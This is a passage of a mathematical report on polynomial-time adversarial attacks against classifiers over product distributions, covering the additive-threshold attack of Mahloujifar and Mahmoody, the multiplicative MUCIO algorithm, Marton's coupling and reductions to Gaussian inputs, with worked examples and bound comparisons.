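The lower bounds apply only to attackers who receive membership answers and whose method must work for every S. Many real attackers have more information. Suppose the system with the hidden string also returned the number of bits on which a query agrees with a. The attacker could flip each bit of x in turn and check whether this number rose. This would reveal all of a in about 10,000 queries, each within one flip of x. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody note that some papers on black-box attacks give the attacker similar numerical output, the probability that the classifier assigns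 to each label.

Attackers who know a network's weights can estimate the effect of a small change to each input coordinate with one gradient computation. The argument that turns a local search into a fixed list does not apply to either kind of attacker, because the answers they receive before the first success are not all the same.

Some error regions are also much easier to hit than a hidden half-space. For example, suppose a classifier errs only when the first seven bits are all 1, and three of those bits are 0 in the original input. Flipping 304 random bits out of 10,000 changes those three and none of the other four about once in 40,000 tries, which an ordinary computer can easily run. The lower bounds show that local search with yes-or-no answers fails against some sets, but they don't guarantee that it will fail against a particular classifier.

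## The first polynomial-time attack: acting on additive changes in success probability

In the attack of Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, the attacker goes through the input one coordinate at a time, either keeping the original value or replacing it, and never goes back. It decides by estimating how each choice would affect its chance of ending in S if it drew all the later coordinates at random. The method grew out of an attack in *A Lower Bound for Adaptively-Secure Collective Coin-Flipping Protocols* (Kalai, Komargodski and Raz, 2018) against protocols in which each participant sends one bit.

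### Partial expectations

The partial expectation of the first i coordinates is the probability that the point lies in S when those coordinates are fixed and the others are drawn at random. Before the attacker fixes anything, it equals ε. Once all n coordinates are fixed, it is 1 if the point lies in S and 0 otherwise. The attacker tries to raise the partial expectation from ε to 1.

The proof of McDiarmid's inequality tracked a similar quantity, the expected final value of a function as the coordinates are revealed one by one. Here too, each random coordinate changes the partial expectation by an amount that averages zero. If one value of a coordinate lowers the partial expectation, another must raise it, so the attacker can always choose a value that does not lower it.

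### The rule for each coordinate

The attacker chooses a threshold τ in advance. At coordinate i, with the earlier coordinates already settled, it does the following:

1. If some value would raise the partial expectation by at least τ, it inserts the value that raises it most, whatever the original value was.
2. If no value would do that, but the original value lowers the partial expectation by at least τ, it again inserts the best available value.
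3. Otherwise it keeps the original value.

We call the first kind of replacement a raise and the second a rescue. Rescues are never necessary for fair bits, because the two values of a fair bit move the partial expectation by equal amounts in opposite directions. They matter when a coordinate has a rare, harmful value. Suppose the partial expectation is 0.5, and the next coordinate has a 1% chance of taking a value that lowers it to 0.203, while every other value raises it to 0.503. With τ = 0.2, no raise is available, but the attacker replaces the harmful value if it occurs. The attacker must therefore see the original value before deciding whether to replace it.

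### A five-bit example

Let S be the set of five-bit strings with at least three ones, so that ε = 1/2, and let τ = 0.2. The original string is 01000.

| Coordinate | Original bit | Partial expectation before | If the bit is 1 | If the bit is 0 | Action | Partial expectation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6875 | 0.3125 | keep | 0.3125 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.3125 | 0.5 | 0.125 | keep | 0.5 |
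| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | change to 1 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 | change to 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | keep | 1 |

The result, 01110, is two flips from the original, and no member of S is closer. The first bit lowered the attacker's chance of success by 0.1875, just under the threshold, so the attacker left it unchanged.

Because of that tolerance, the attack sometimes fails. If the string starts with 000, each zero lowers the partial expectation by less than 0.2, so the attack accepts all three. The partial expectation is then 0, and no later change can raise it. Over all 32 strings, the attack ends in S for 28 and changes 0.69 bits on average. Lowering τ to 0.15 makes it succeed on every string but raises the average to 1.25 bits.

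An attacker who looked at the whole string first would need only 0.72 flips on average to succeed every time. The rule spends more because it ignores the coordinates still to come. With τ = 0.15 it turns 00111 into 11111, although 00111 was in S already. (An attacker can avoid this particular waste by querying the original point before it starts.)

### Why the attack succeeds

Assume for now that the attacker knows every partial expectation exactly. Let tᵢ be the change in the partial expectation at coordinate i if the attacker keeps the original value, and 0 if the attacker replaces it. Replacements never lower the partial expectation, so its final value is at least ε + t₁ + … + tₙ. If the attack fails, the final value is 0, so the sum of the tᵢ is at most −ε.

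Such a fall is unlikely for two reasons. First, every tᵢ is smaller than τ in size, since otherwise the attacker would have replaced the coordinate. Second, tᵢ averages at least zero given everything that has happened so far. When a raise is available, tᵢ is 0. When none is available, the change caused by the original value averages zero, and a rescue replaces a large negative change with 0, which can only increase the average. This step relies on independence, which ensures that the original value of coordinate i is still a fresh draw from its own distribution, whatever the attacker did to the earlier coordinates.

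A running total whose steps average exactly zero, given the past, is a martingale. If the steps average zero or more, it is a submartingale, and Azuma's inequality limits how far it can fall. When n steps each have size at most τ, the total reaches −s or lower with probability at most exp(−s²/(2nτ²)). Setting s = ε gives

probability of failure ≤ exp(−ε²/(2nτ²)).

With τ = ε/√(2n ln(1/δ)), the right-hand side equals δ.

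### How many coordinates it changes

The partial expectation starts at ε and cannot go above 1, so its total gain is at most 1 − ε. If every replacement raised it by at least τ, there could be only about 1/τ replacements.

Etesami and colleagues write in their summary of the attack that every replacement gains that much. This is true of raises, but a rescue may barely increase the partial expectation from its previous value. In the example with the rare harmful value, the rescue moves it only from 0.5 to 0.503. The original value would have lowered it to 0.203, and the rescue's gain of 0.3 is measured from there.

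The count still works on average. Without rescues, the expected change at such a coordinate would be zero. Each rescue improves on the original value by at least τ, so the expected change with rescues is at least τ times the probability of making one. The same inequality holds trivially for raises. Adding up over all coordinates, τ times the expected number of replacements is at most 1 − ε, and therefore

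expected number of replacements ≤ (1 − ε)/τ = ((1 − ε)/ε) · √(2n ln(1/δ)).

Suppose the input is 10,000 fair bits, S is the set of strings with at least 5,000 ones, and δ = 1%. The bound is 304 replacements. The threshold τ is about 0.0016, and the first bit can move the partial expectation by 0.004, so the attacker begins by setting bits to 1. After about 133 bits, roughly half of which were already 1, the partial expectation has reached 0.91. One more bit would move it by less than τ, so the attacker stops changing bits until a run of zeros lowers the partial expectation or the remaining bits become more influential.

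### Replacing exact expectations with samples

Computing a partial expectation exactly could require checking every completion of a prefix, which takes exponential time. The attacker instead draws many random completions, queries the membership oracle on each, and uses the fraction that lie in S. Ten million completions give a typical error of at most 0.00016, about a tenth of the threshold in the last example. The proof needs much more accuracy because small errors could add up over n coordinates, so it uses a tolerance γ below both ε/(20n) and δ/(8n), among other limits.

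The attacker also cannot find the best replacement by trying every value if a coordinate is a whole labelled photograph. Instead, it draws about (1/γ) ln(2/γ) fresh values from that coordinate's distribution, estimates the partial expectation for each, and uses the best of them.

This search can miss an excellent value that is very rare. But the proof requires the kept coordinates to make small steps, not the attacker to find the best value. A value too rare to appear among the fresh draws is also very unlikely to be the original value, so large upward steps at kept coordinates are rare enough to fit within the allowance for errors.

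The final analysis allots half of the failure probability δ to an unlucky run of kept coordinates and half to bad estimates. The running time is polynomial but far from practical, on the order of n¹²ℓ/(εδ)⁵, where ℓ is the number of bits needed to write down a coordinate.

These samples are the distant queries that the lower bounds on local search require. They come close to the point the attacker will return only when it is choosing the last coordinates.

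### The theorem, with numbers

In this report's notation, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's theorem covers every product distribution and every target set S of probability ε. Given the two oracles, a polynomial-time algorithm turns a random point into a member of S with probability at least 1 − δ, and its average budget is at most

(2/ε) · √(n ln(2/δ)).

The algorithm tampers online, meaning that its decision on coordinate i uses only the coordinates up to i. An attacker altering a test input doesn't need this property, because they can see the whole input. The property is useful when the coordinates are training examples that arrive one after another.

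The next table compares the bound for n = 10,000 and δ = 1% with the radius that McDiarmid's inequality gives for 99% of inputs.

| Initial measure ε | Average budget of the attack | Radius within which 99% of inputs have a member of S |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 921 | 211 |
| 10% | 4,604 | 259 |
| 5% | 9,207 | 274 |
| 1% | 46,036 | 304 |

At ε = 50%, the efficient attacker's guarantee is a little over four times the existence bound. Part of this gap comes from loose analysis, since the version with exact partial expectations needs only 304 replacements on average. At ε = 1%, the theorem allows 46,000 changes to an input with 10,000 coordinates, so it guarantees nothing. On uniform bits, drawing fresh strings until one lands in S changes about 5,000 coordinates, and the theorem gives a smaller bound only when ε is above roughly 9%.

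The problem is that the attack's budget scales as 1/ε, so cutting the error rate from 50% to 1% multiplies the budget by fifty. In the existence bound, ε appears inside a logarithm and a square root, so the same cut increases the radius by less than half.

### Why small error rates defeat the method

The kept coordinates together can move the partial expectation by about τ√n in either direction. An attack that starts from 1/2 can tolerate a fairly large fall, but one that starts from ε = 0.01 fails if the expectation falls by 0.01. The threshold τ must therefore be well below ε/√n. But a lower threshold makes the attacker replace coordinates for smaller gains, up to about √n/ε of them. When ε falls to 1/√n, which is an error rate of 1% for 10,000 coordinates, this bound reaches n and allows the attacker to replace every coordinate.

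Keeping τ large does not solve the problem, because if τ is larger than ε, a single coordinate can reduce the partial expectation from ε to 0 without triggering a replacement.

The bound is a worst case, and the attack can make far fewer changes on particular sets. In the earlier example of 10,000-bit strings with at least 5,117 ones, ε is about 1%. With exact partial expectations and a threshold of 0.000033, the attacker sets roughly the first 535 bits to 1, changing about 270 of them. The partial expectation is then 99.9%, and the attacker makes few further changes.

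Other sets do make the rule waste its budget. Suppose the first 9,999 coordinates are fair bits and the last is a random number between 0 and 1. The classifier errs when this last number is below

0.01 + 0.00004 × (number of ones − number of zeros).

The error rate is again about 1%. Setting any bit to 1 raises the partial expectation by about 0.00004, which is just over the threshold, so the attacker sets all 9,999 bits to 1, changing about 5,000 of them. This raises the partial expectation only to about 0.41. The attacker then replaces the last coordinate with a small number, which puts the input in the error region. For almost every input, changing that last coordinate alone would have been enough.

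A gain of 0.00004 matters when the partial expectation is about to fall to zero, but it hardly justifies a change when the expectation is already 0.3. The additive rule uses the same threshold in both cases, so the threshold must be tiny to protect the attack at its start.

### What follows for classifiers

The evasion result follows when S is the error region. If test inputs come from a product distribution and a classifier is wrong on a fraction ε of them, a polynomial-time attacker can raise its error to at least 1 − δ within the same average budget. Because the same attack works on every classifier, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody state the result as a limit on the classification problem that holds for any learning algorithm.

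For constant ε and δ, the budget grows like √n. It is still √n up to powers of log n if ε shrinks no faster than 1 over a power of log n. If δ shrinks like 1 over a power of n, the budget remains a vanishing fraction of the input as long as ε is well above (log n)/√n.

These results apply when n is large, and the n required can be very large. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody describe their attacks as raising the error from 1% to 99%. By their formula, the average budget for that increase drops below a tenth of the coordinates only when the input has more than 21 million coordinates. In their 2018 preprint, they called the results "strong barriers" to relying on computational hardness. In the abstract of the 2019 published version, they wrote "some barriers" instead and limited the claim about evasion attacks to specific spaces.

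### Two open questions

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody asked how small the initial error ε can be before an efficient attack becomes impossible. The existence theorem works for any ε that shrinks more slowly than exponentially in n, while their algorithm stops working when ε is around 1/√n. Many classifiers could have error rates between these two limits. Etesami and colleagues point out that standard learning algorithms can reach error rates that shrink like 1 over a power of the number of training examples, which may well be below 1/√n. If no better attack existed, a defender could hope to escape efficient attackers just by training an accurate enough classifier. Etesami and colleagues found such an attack later in 2019, and it works for ε as small as 1 over any fixed power of n.

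They also asked which other concentrated spaces have efficient attacks, and gave Gaussian inputs under Euclidean distance as an example. The Hamming-distance theorem applies to Gaussian inputs but does not limit how far the point moves in Euclidean distance. That case stayed open until *New Algorithmic Directions in Optimal Transport and Applications for Product Spaces* (2025) settled it with methods from optimal transport, the study of how to turn one probability distribution into another while moving probability mass as little as possible.

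## The tight attack: acting on multiplicative changes in success probability

Etesami and colleagues removed this weakness by measuring changes in the partial expectation as ratios. A coordinate that moves it from 0.01 to 0.02 doubles the attacker's chance of success, while one that moves it from 0.50 to 0.51 multiplies that chance by only 1.02. Their algorithm, MUCIO ("MUltiplicative Conditional Influence Optimizer"), goes through the input in the same order and uses the same partial expectations, but acts only on changes by a large enough factor. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs with 10,000 coordinates, the guaranteed average budget drops from 46,036 changes to 303.

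### The rule

The attacker chooses a small number λ in advance. Let p be the partial expectation just before coordinate i. The attacker then does the following:

1. If some value would raise the partial expectation to at least e^λ · p, it inserts the value that raises it most, whatever the original value was.
2. If no value would do that, but the original value would lower it to e^(−λ) · p or less, it again inserts the best available value.
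3. Otherwise it keeps the original value.

For small λ, e^λ is close to 1 + λ, so with λ = 0.03 the attacker reacts to changes of about 3% in either direction. As before, we call the first kind of replacement a raise and the second a rescue.

If the attacker knows the partial expectations exactly, this attack never fails. The partial expectation starts at ε > 0. If it is p before a step, keeping the coordinate leaves it above e^(−λ) · p, and replacing the coordinate leaves it at p or higher, so no step can bring it to zero. After the last coordinate it is either 0 or 1, so it must be 1, and the point lies in S.

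The five-bit example from the previous section shows the difference between the additive and multiplicative rules. S is still the set of strings with at least three ones, but the original string is now 00000, on which the additive rule with threshold 0.2 fails. With λ = 0.527, the attacker reacts when the success probability would change by a factor of at least 1.69 or at most 0.59.

| Coordinate | Partial expectation before | If the bit is 1 | If the bit is 0 | Action | Partial expectation after |
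|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6875 (× 1.38) | 0.3125 (× 0.63) | keep 0 | 0.3125 |
| 2 | 0.3125 | 0.5 (× 1.60) | 0.125 (× 0.40) | rescue, change to 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 (× 1.50) | 0.25 (× 0.50) | rescue, change to 1 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1 (× 1.33) | 0.5 (× 0.67) | keep 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 (× 2) | 0 (× 0) | raise, change to 1 | 1 |

The result is 01101, and no string in S is closer to 00000. Rescues now occur even with fair bits. The two values of a fair bit still change the partial expectation by equal amounts, but the decrease is larger as a ratio.

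Over all 32 strings, MUCIO always ends in S and changes 0.84 bits on average. The additive rule needed 1.25 to succeed every time, and an attacker who sees the whole string first needs 0.72.

### The average number of changes

The proof tracks ln(1/p), which starts at ln(1/ε) and ends at 0. Etesami and colleagues show that each coordinate lowers it, on average, by at least λ times the probability of a change, minus λ²/2.

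This is immediate for a raise, since p grows by a factor of at least e^λ. Suppose no raise is available, and let R be the factor by which the original value would multiply p. R averages 1, because the partial expectation is an average over the possible values of the next coordinate. R also stays below e^λ, because otherwise a raise would be available. Let t be the larger of R and e^(−λ). Then t lies between e^(−λ) and e^λ, and its average is at least 1.

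If the attacker keeps the original value, p changes by a factor of t. If it makes a rescue, then t = e^(−λ), and the inserted value multiplies p by at least 1 = e^λ · t. So ln p rises by at least ln t, plus λ if there is a rescue.

We now bound the average of ln t. Since ln t lies in an interval of length 2λ, the average of t is at most exp(average of ln t + λ²/2), by the lemma used to prove McDiarmid's inequality. The average of t is at least 1, so the average of ln t is at least −λ²/2. This small loss comes from compounding. For example, a 3% gain followed by a 3% loss leaves 99.91% of the starting value.

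Adding up over all n coordinates gives

λ · E[changes] − nλ²/2 ≤ ln(1/ε),

which rearranges to

E[changes] ≤ ln(1/ε)/λ + nλ/2.

The first term pays for the climb from ε to 1, and the second pays for the losses from compounding. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at λ = √(2 ln(1/ε)/n), and the bound becomes

E[changes] ≤ √(2n ln(1/ε)).

For n = 10,000 and ε = 1%, λ is about 0.030 and each term is about 152, so the total is about 303. This is exactly twice the bound that McDiarmid's inequality gives on the average distance to S.

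In the first 10,000-coordinate example from the previous section, the classifier errs on strings with at least 5,117 ones. An attacker using the multiplicative rule with exact partial expectations changes about 130 bits on average, compared with about 270 under the additive rule and a minimum of about 117.

In the second, whether an input is in the error region depends almost entirely on the last coordinate and only slightly on the 9,999 fair bits. The additive rule changed about 5,000 bits before reaching the last coordinate. Each bit moves the partial expectation by about 0.4% of its value, far below the 3% at which MUCIO acts. For at least 97% of inputs, MUCIO therefore keeps all 9,999 bits and replaces only the last coordinate.

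### A budget that holds for almost every input

Some inputs may need far more changes than the average of 303. Markov's inequality only shows that 99% of inputs need fewer than about 30,300 changes, which is useless because there are only 10,000 coordinates.

Etesami and colleagues prove a much stronger bound by induction over the coordinates. An equivalent argument tracks e^(λK)/p, where K is the number of changes so far. This quantity starts at 1/ε and ends at e^(λK), because p ends at 1.

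A raise multiplies the numerator by at most e^λ and the denominator by at least e^λ, so it cannot increase the quantity. When no raise is available, the comparison with t from the previous proof shows that the quantity grows by a factor of at most 1/t. Since t lies between e^(−λ) and e^λ, the product (t − e^(−λ))(t − e^λ) is at most 0, and rearranging gives

1/t ≤ e^λ + e^(−λ) − t.

The average of t is at least 1, so the average of 1/t is at most e^λ + e^(−λ) − 1, which is at most e^(λ²). After n coordinates, the average of e^(λK) is therefore at most e^(nλ²)/ε. Markov's inequality now gives

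Pr[K ≥ k] ≤ e^(nλ² − kλ)/ε.

With λ = k/(2n), the right-hand side is e^(−k²/(4n))/ε, which equals δ when

k = 2 · √(n ln(1/(εδ))).

The attacker can stop after k changes, because it would need more on at most a fraction δ of inputs. For n = 10,000 and ε = δ = 1%, k is about 607.

In the parameter settings at the end of the proof, Etesami and colleagues' preprint mistakenly gives the budget as √(2n · ln(8/δ) · ln(2/ε)), with a product of logarithms where the tail bound gives a sum. When ε and δ are both 1%, the printed formula gives 842 changes, more than necessary. At ε = 50% and δ = 1%, it gives about 430, fewer than the 460 that the tail bound requires. The sum agrees with their theorem, whose budget is a constant times √(n ln(1/(εδ))).

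The following table compares the guarantees for n = 10,000 and δ = 1%.

| Initial measure ε | Additive attack, average | MUCIO, average | MUCIO, for 99% of inputs | Existence bound for 99% of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 921 | 118 | 460 | 211 |
| 10% | 4,604 | 215 | 526 | 259 |
| 5% | 9,207 | 245 | 551 | 274 |
| 1% | 46,036 | 303 | 607 | 304 |
| 0.0001% | 460 million | 526 | 858 | 415 |

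For every ε and δ, MUCIO's budget for almost all inputs is between 2 and 2.83 times the existence bound from McDiarmid's inequality. When Etesami and colleagues call their bound optimal, they mean optimal up to a constant factor.

The theorem also applies to much shorter inputs than before. For raising the error from 1% to 99%, the additive attack's average budget falls below a tenth of the input only when the input has more than 21 million coordinates. MUCIO's average budget falls below a tenth at about 920 coordinates, and its budget for 99% of inputs falls below a tenth at about 3,700.

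This answers Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's question of how small the initial error can be for an efficient attack to work. Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million raises MUCIO's average budget only from 303 to 526. The attacker's running time grows with 1/ε, so the theorem still doesn't cover error rates that shrink faster than every power of 1/n. The random-set example showed that no attacker with only the two oracles can avoid this growth for every S.

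### Giving up when the chance becomes too small

The proofs so far assume exact partial expectations. Estimating them is harder here than for the additive rule, because the attacker must know p to within a small percentage of its value. If p is 1%, about 11 million random completions give a typical error of 0.3% of p, which is accurate enough to recognise a 3% relative change. If p is 10⁻¹⁰, the same relative accuracy takes about 10¹⁵ completions.

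The rule allows p to become that small. Each kept coordinate can lower p by almost a factor of e^λ, so in the worst case 10,000 kept coordinates would reduce it to around 10⁻¹³⁴. An attacker who followed the rule to the end could need exponential time.

Etesami and colleagues therefore add an abort step. If the partial expectation falls to ε · e^(−T) or lower, for a suitable T, the attacker leaves all remaining coordinates unchanged. Aborting can only reduce the number of changes, so both budget bounds still hold. It also lowers the probability of success, and they have to show that this loss is small.

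Only kept coordinates can lower p. Let yᵢ be the change in ln p at coordinate i if the attacker keeps it, and 0 otherwise. Each yᵢ lies between −λ and λ and averages at least −λ²/2, given everything before it. The running total therefore drifts down by at most nλ²/2, and Azuma's inequality limits how much further it can fall:

Pr[total ≤ −T] ≤ exp(−(T − nλ²/2)²/(2nλ²)).

With the λ that minimises the average budget, nλ²/2 equals ln(1/ε). Choosing

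T = ln(1/ε) + 2 · √(ln(1/ε) · ln(2n/δ))

makes the bound δ/(2n). The attacker could abort at any of the n coordinates, so the total probability of aborting is at most δ/2. The other half of δ covers errors in the estimates.

For n = 10,000 and ε = δ = 1%, T is about 21, and the attacker gives up when the partial expectation reaches about 8 × 10⁻¹². This cutoff is never below ε³δ/(2n), which keeps the running time polynomial, because the number of completions needed to estimate p well is proportional to 1/p, and the attacker no longer needs to estimate p once it has fallen below the cutoff. The search for a replacement value works as in the additive attack.

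The theorem shows that the problem has no exponential barrier, but the attack still needs too many queries to run on a 10,000-coordinate input. Etesami and colleagues use 8/(γ³ · ε · e^(−T)) completions for each estimate, where γ = δ/(24n²) is the permitted relative error. In the example, this is about 10⁴⁶ completions. Combining their settings with the cutoff above gives a total on the order of n¹³/(ε⁶δ⁷) queries.

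### Coordinates with different costs

Some coordinates may be harder to change than others, perhaps because a defender monitors them more closely. The weighted Hamming distance therefore gives each coordinate i a weight αᵢ and adds up the weights of the changed coordinates. To make budgets comparable, Etesami and colleagues scale the weights so that their squares add up to n, as they do when every weight is 1.

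The algorithm changes only in its thresholds, which become the factors e^(λαᵢ) and e^(−λαᵢ) at coordinate i. A coordinate with a larger weight αᵢ must therefore have a larger effect on the partial expectation before the attacker acts on it. Suppose that half of 10,000 coordinates have weight 1.4 and the other half have weight 0.2. With λ = 0.030, the attacker acts on a coordinate of weight 1.4 only when this changes the partial expectation by at least about 4.3%, compared with 0.6% for a coordinate of weight 0.2.

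In the proof, the compounding loss at coordinate i becomes λ²αᵢ²/2. The αᵢ² sum to n, so the total loss is still nλ²/2, and the bounds on the weighted number of changes are the same as the earlier bounds on the unweighted number.

The proof also works if the weight αᵢ depends on the coordinates before i, since the attacker knows those when it decides whether to change coordinate i. It does not give an algorithmic version of Talagrand's inequality, which allows the weights to depend on the whole input x. That inequality guarantees that, for all but a fraction δ of inputs and for every choice of weights whose squares add up to n, some point of S is within weighted Hamming distance 2√(n ln(1/(εδ))). MUCIO achieves the same bound, but only for weights that are fixed or depend on earlier coordinates.

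The extra freedom can make a large difference. In a list of 10,000 random numbers, the longest increasing subsequence typically has a little under 200 numbers. Changing one number in the list changes this length by at most 1, so McDiarmid's inequality bounds the length's typical variation at the order of √10,000, or 100. But the length can fall only if a number in a given longest subsequence changes. With Talagrand's inequality, all the weight can go on those 200 or so numbers, which reduces the bound to the order of √200, or about 14. Identifying those numbers requires seeing the entire list.

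An attacker who has the whole input could compute such costs before starting, but the proof would then fail, because MUCIO's partial expectations are taken over fresh random draws of the later coordinates. If α₁ depends on those coordinates, knowing α₁ gives information about them, so they are no longer fresh. Etesami and colleagues leave open whether an efficient algorithm for Talagrand's inequality exists.

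### Moving a function's value to its mean

Concentration results usually describe how close a function stays to its mean, whereas MUCIO searches for a member of a set. Etesami and colleagues connect the two with an algorithmic version of McDiarmid's inequality. Let f be a function of n independent coordinates that changes by at most 1 when one coordinate changes, and let η be its mean. Given a random x with an unusually high f(x), the task is to find a nearby y with f(y) at most η + γ, for some small γ.

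For the number of ones in a random string this is trivial, because the attacker can turn ones into zeros until the count is low enough. For a general f, there may be no single change that visibly helps. MUCIO can still solve the problem by taking S to be the set of points where f is at most η + γ, provided S is not too small. By McDiarmid's inequality, S has probability at least 1 − exp(−2γ²/n), or about 2γ²/n.

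With n = 10,000 and γ = 1/2, this lower bound is about 0.00005. MUCIO then brings at least 99% of inputs to at most 1/2 above the mean, with at most 762 changes. The additive attack could not do this, because S is well below its limit of about 1/√n. An attacker who doesn't know η can estimate it by averaging f over random points.

An attacker who wants a value close to the mean rather than far below it can undo the changes one at a time. Each step changes f by at most 1, so if f(x) was above the mean, some point on the way back has a value within 1 of the mean.

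The algorithm also gives a proof that f is concentrated. Since 762 changes can alter f by at most 762, at least 99% of points must have had f(x) below η + 763 before the changes. An averaging argument can replace McDiarmid's inequality as the source of the lower bound on the probability of S, so the proof is not circular. The values of f span a range of at most n, so if S had probability less than γ/(n + γ), the values outside S would raise the mean above η. For γ = 1/2 this gives practically the same lower bound, 0.00005. The resulting concentration bound is weaker than McDiarmid's by a factor of about √(log n).

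### Marton's coupling

Many of the proofs in this area come from information theory, as Raginsky and Sason note in *Concentration of Measure Inequalities and Their Communication and Information-Theoretic Applications*. One of them, Katalin Marton's 1986 proof, also handles the coordinates one at a time. Etesami and colleagues list it among the proofs that show only that a nearby point exists, but its main construction is close to being an algorithm.

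Marton's method builds a coupling, which is a way of drawing two random points jointly so that each has a prescribed distribution. Here x comes from the product distribution, and y comes from the same distribution conditioned on landing in S. The aim is to make x and y agree in as many coordinates as possible.

The coupling can be written as a procedure that uses the same ratio R as MUCIO, the factor by which the original value would multiply the partial expectation. If R is at least 1, the procedure keeps the original value. If R is below 1, it keeps the value with probability R and otherwise draws a replacement from the values that raise the partial expectation, favouring those that raise it more. For example, a value that would lower the attacker's chance by 2% (R = 0.98) is replaced with probability 2%, whereas MUCIO with λ = 0.030 would always keep it.

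The bound on the number of changes comes from relative entropy, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Between a random member of S and an unrestricted random point, it equals ln(1/ε). This total splits into one contribution Dᵢ per coordinate, and Pinsker's inequality says that the probability of a change at coordinate i is at most √(Dᵢ/2). The sum of these square roots is largest when all the contributions are equal, so the average number of changes is at most

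n · √(ln(1/ε)/(2n)) = √(n ln(1/ε)/2).

For n = 10,000 and ε = 1% this is 152, half of MUCIO's bound.

An attacker can estimate the ratios by sampling, as MUCIO does. Very small partial expectations are less of a problem than they are for MUCIO. Under the coupling, 1/p never increases on average, so the chance that p ever falls to aε or below is at most a, for any a between 0 and 1. With ε = 1%, the attacker could give up when p reaches 0.00005 and lose at most half a percentage point of success, whereas MUCIO's analysis needed a cutoff near 10⁻¹¹.

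Neither procedure is better on every set. When S consists of the strings with at least 5,117 ones, the coupling changes about 133 bits on average and MUCIO about 130. When the last coordinate almost completely determines whether a string is in S, the coupling changes about 20 of the 9,999 earlier bits because thousands of tiny replacement probabilities add up, while MUCIO usually changes none of them.

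Marton's argument also bounds only the average number of changes this procedure makes. To show that almost every point is close to S, it applies the average bound again, to the set of points far from S. This proves that nearby points in S exist, but it doesn't bound the number of changes the coupling makes on a particular input. MUCIO's tail bound applies to the number of changes the algorithm itself makes.

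### Exact budgets for uniform bits, and very small budgets

For uniform bits, *Polynomial-time targeted attacks on coin tossing for any number of corruptions* (Etesami, Gao and colleagues, 2021) removes the remaining constant factor. Its polynomial-time attack comes arbitrarily close to Harper's bound, the best that even an unbounded attacker can guarantee. In the 10,000-bit example with ε = 1%, the attack needs 233 changes to reach S from almost exactly 99% of inputs, compared with MUCIO's guarantee of 607. It still decides on each bit without seeing the later ones, so for sets of this size the attacker loses nothing in the worst case by working online.

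The attack starts with a budget of k changes and tracks how many remain. At each bit, it can keep the original value, which saves a change but may leave a lower partial expectation, or flip it, which uses up a change. For each option, it computes how large a Hamming ball with the resulting partial expectation would become if expanded by the number of changes remaining, and it chooses the option with the larger result. For probabilities that fall between those of two Hamming balls, it interpolates linearly. Etesami, Gao and colleagues prove by induction on the number of bits that this strategy does at least as well on every set S as it would on a Hamming ball of the same probability.

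The same paper deals with attackers who can make only a few changes. MUCIO's tail bound is of no use below 2√(n ln(1/ε)) changes, because it then allows a failure probability of 1. That threshold is 429 for n = 10,000 and ε = 1%. For an arbitrary product distribution and any budget k, the newer attack raises the probability of landing in S by an amount arbitrarily close to

(1 − (1 − ε/√n)^k) · (1 − e^(−2) − ε).

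With n = 10,000, ε = 50% and ten changes, this raises the probability from 50% to about 51.8%. On uniform bits, the attack that matches Harper's bound reaches about 58% with ten changes.

For these small budgets, Etesami, Gao and colleagues had to go back to the additive rule. In their simplified version, the attacker replaces a coordinate whenever keeping the original value would leave the partial expectation more than a threshold below the best available one. Each replacement then adds at least a fixed amount to the probability of success, even if the attacker stops right after it. The multiplicative rule doesn't guarantee this, since a 3% improvement on a partial expectation of 0.01 adds only 0.0003 unless many more follow.

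## Gaussian and spherical inputs: carrying the attack to other distances

MUCIO works on Gaussian inputs, but its guarantee limits only how many coordinates the attacker changes, not how far each one moves. Suppose an input consists of 10,000 independent standard Gaussian numbers (mean 0, variance 1), and the classifier errs when their sum is at least 233, which happens for about 1% of inputs. An attacker who starts from an input with sum 0 can reach 233 in several ways:

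| Change | Hamming distance | ℓ1 distance | ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise about 58 coordinates by 4 | 58 | 233 | 31 |
| Raise 233 coordinates by 1 | 233 | 233 | 15 |
| Raise all 10,000 coordinates by 0.0233 | 10,000 | 233 | 2.3 |

A typical input has Euclidean length 100, so the change in the first row is almost a third of that length and the change in the last row is about 2%, although the ℓ1 distance is the same in all three rows. MUCIO's changes resemble the one in the first row, because it replaces a coordinate with the best value it can find. A good attack under Hamming distance can therefore be a poor one under Euclidean distance.

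### Reductions between spaces

An attacker can translate a point into a different space where an efficient attack is known, run that attack, and translate the result back. Etesami and colleagues give conditions under which this works and call the pair of translations a reduction. It consists of two efficient maps, which may use random choices: f goes from the original space to the second space, and g returns. There are three conditions:

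1. **The maps preserve the distributions.** Applying f to a random point of the original space gives nearly the distribution of the second space, and g does the same in reverse. In both cases the statistical distance, the largest difference in the probability of any event, is at most α.
2. **The return map is almost Lipschitz.** If two points of the second space are d apart, g sends them to points at most w·d + b apart.
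3. **The round trip ends near its start.** For every x, the point g(f(x)) is within b of x.

Given an input x, the attacker computes u = f(x), runs the known attack on u to get a point v, and returns y = g(v). If the known attack moves points by at most k, then g(v) is within wk + b of g(u) by the second condition, and g(u) is within b of x by the third. So y is within wk + 2b of x.

The attacker must also translate the target set. Let T be the set of points that g sends into S with probability at least ε/2. A random point of the second space lands in S under g with probability at least ε − α, and points outside T contribute at most ε/2 to this probability. T therefore has probability at least ε/2 − α, which is large enough for the known attack if α is small. To test whether a point is in T, the attacker applies g to it many times and queries S on the results. These estimates can misjudge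 points near the threshold, but this does little harm if the attacker reuses its earlier answer for each point. Once the attack reaches a point in T, applying g to that point around 2/ε times is usually enough to produce a member of S.

The known attack is guaranteed to work only on random points of the second space, and f(x) is only approximately random. This lowers the success probability by at most another α.

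Etesami and colleagues' preprint sets the threshold for T at 1/2 instead of ε/2. The proof then fails when g is random and S is small. For example, if g lands in S with probability 1% from every starting point, then S has probability about 1% but T is empty. A threshold of ε/2 repairs the proof and gives exactly the success bound in their theorem.

### Gaussian inputs under ℓ1 distance

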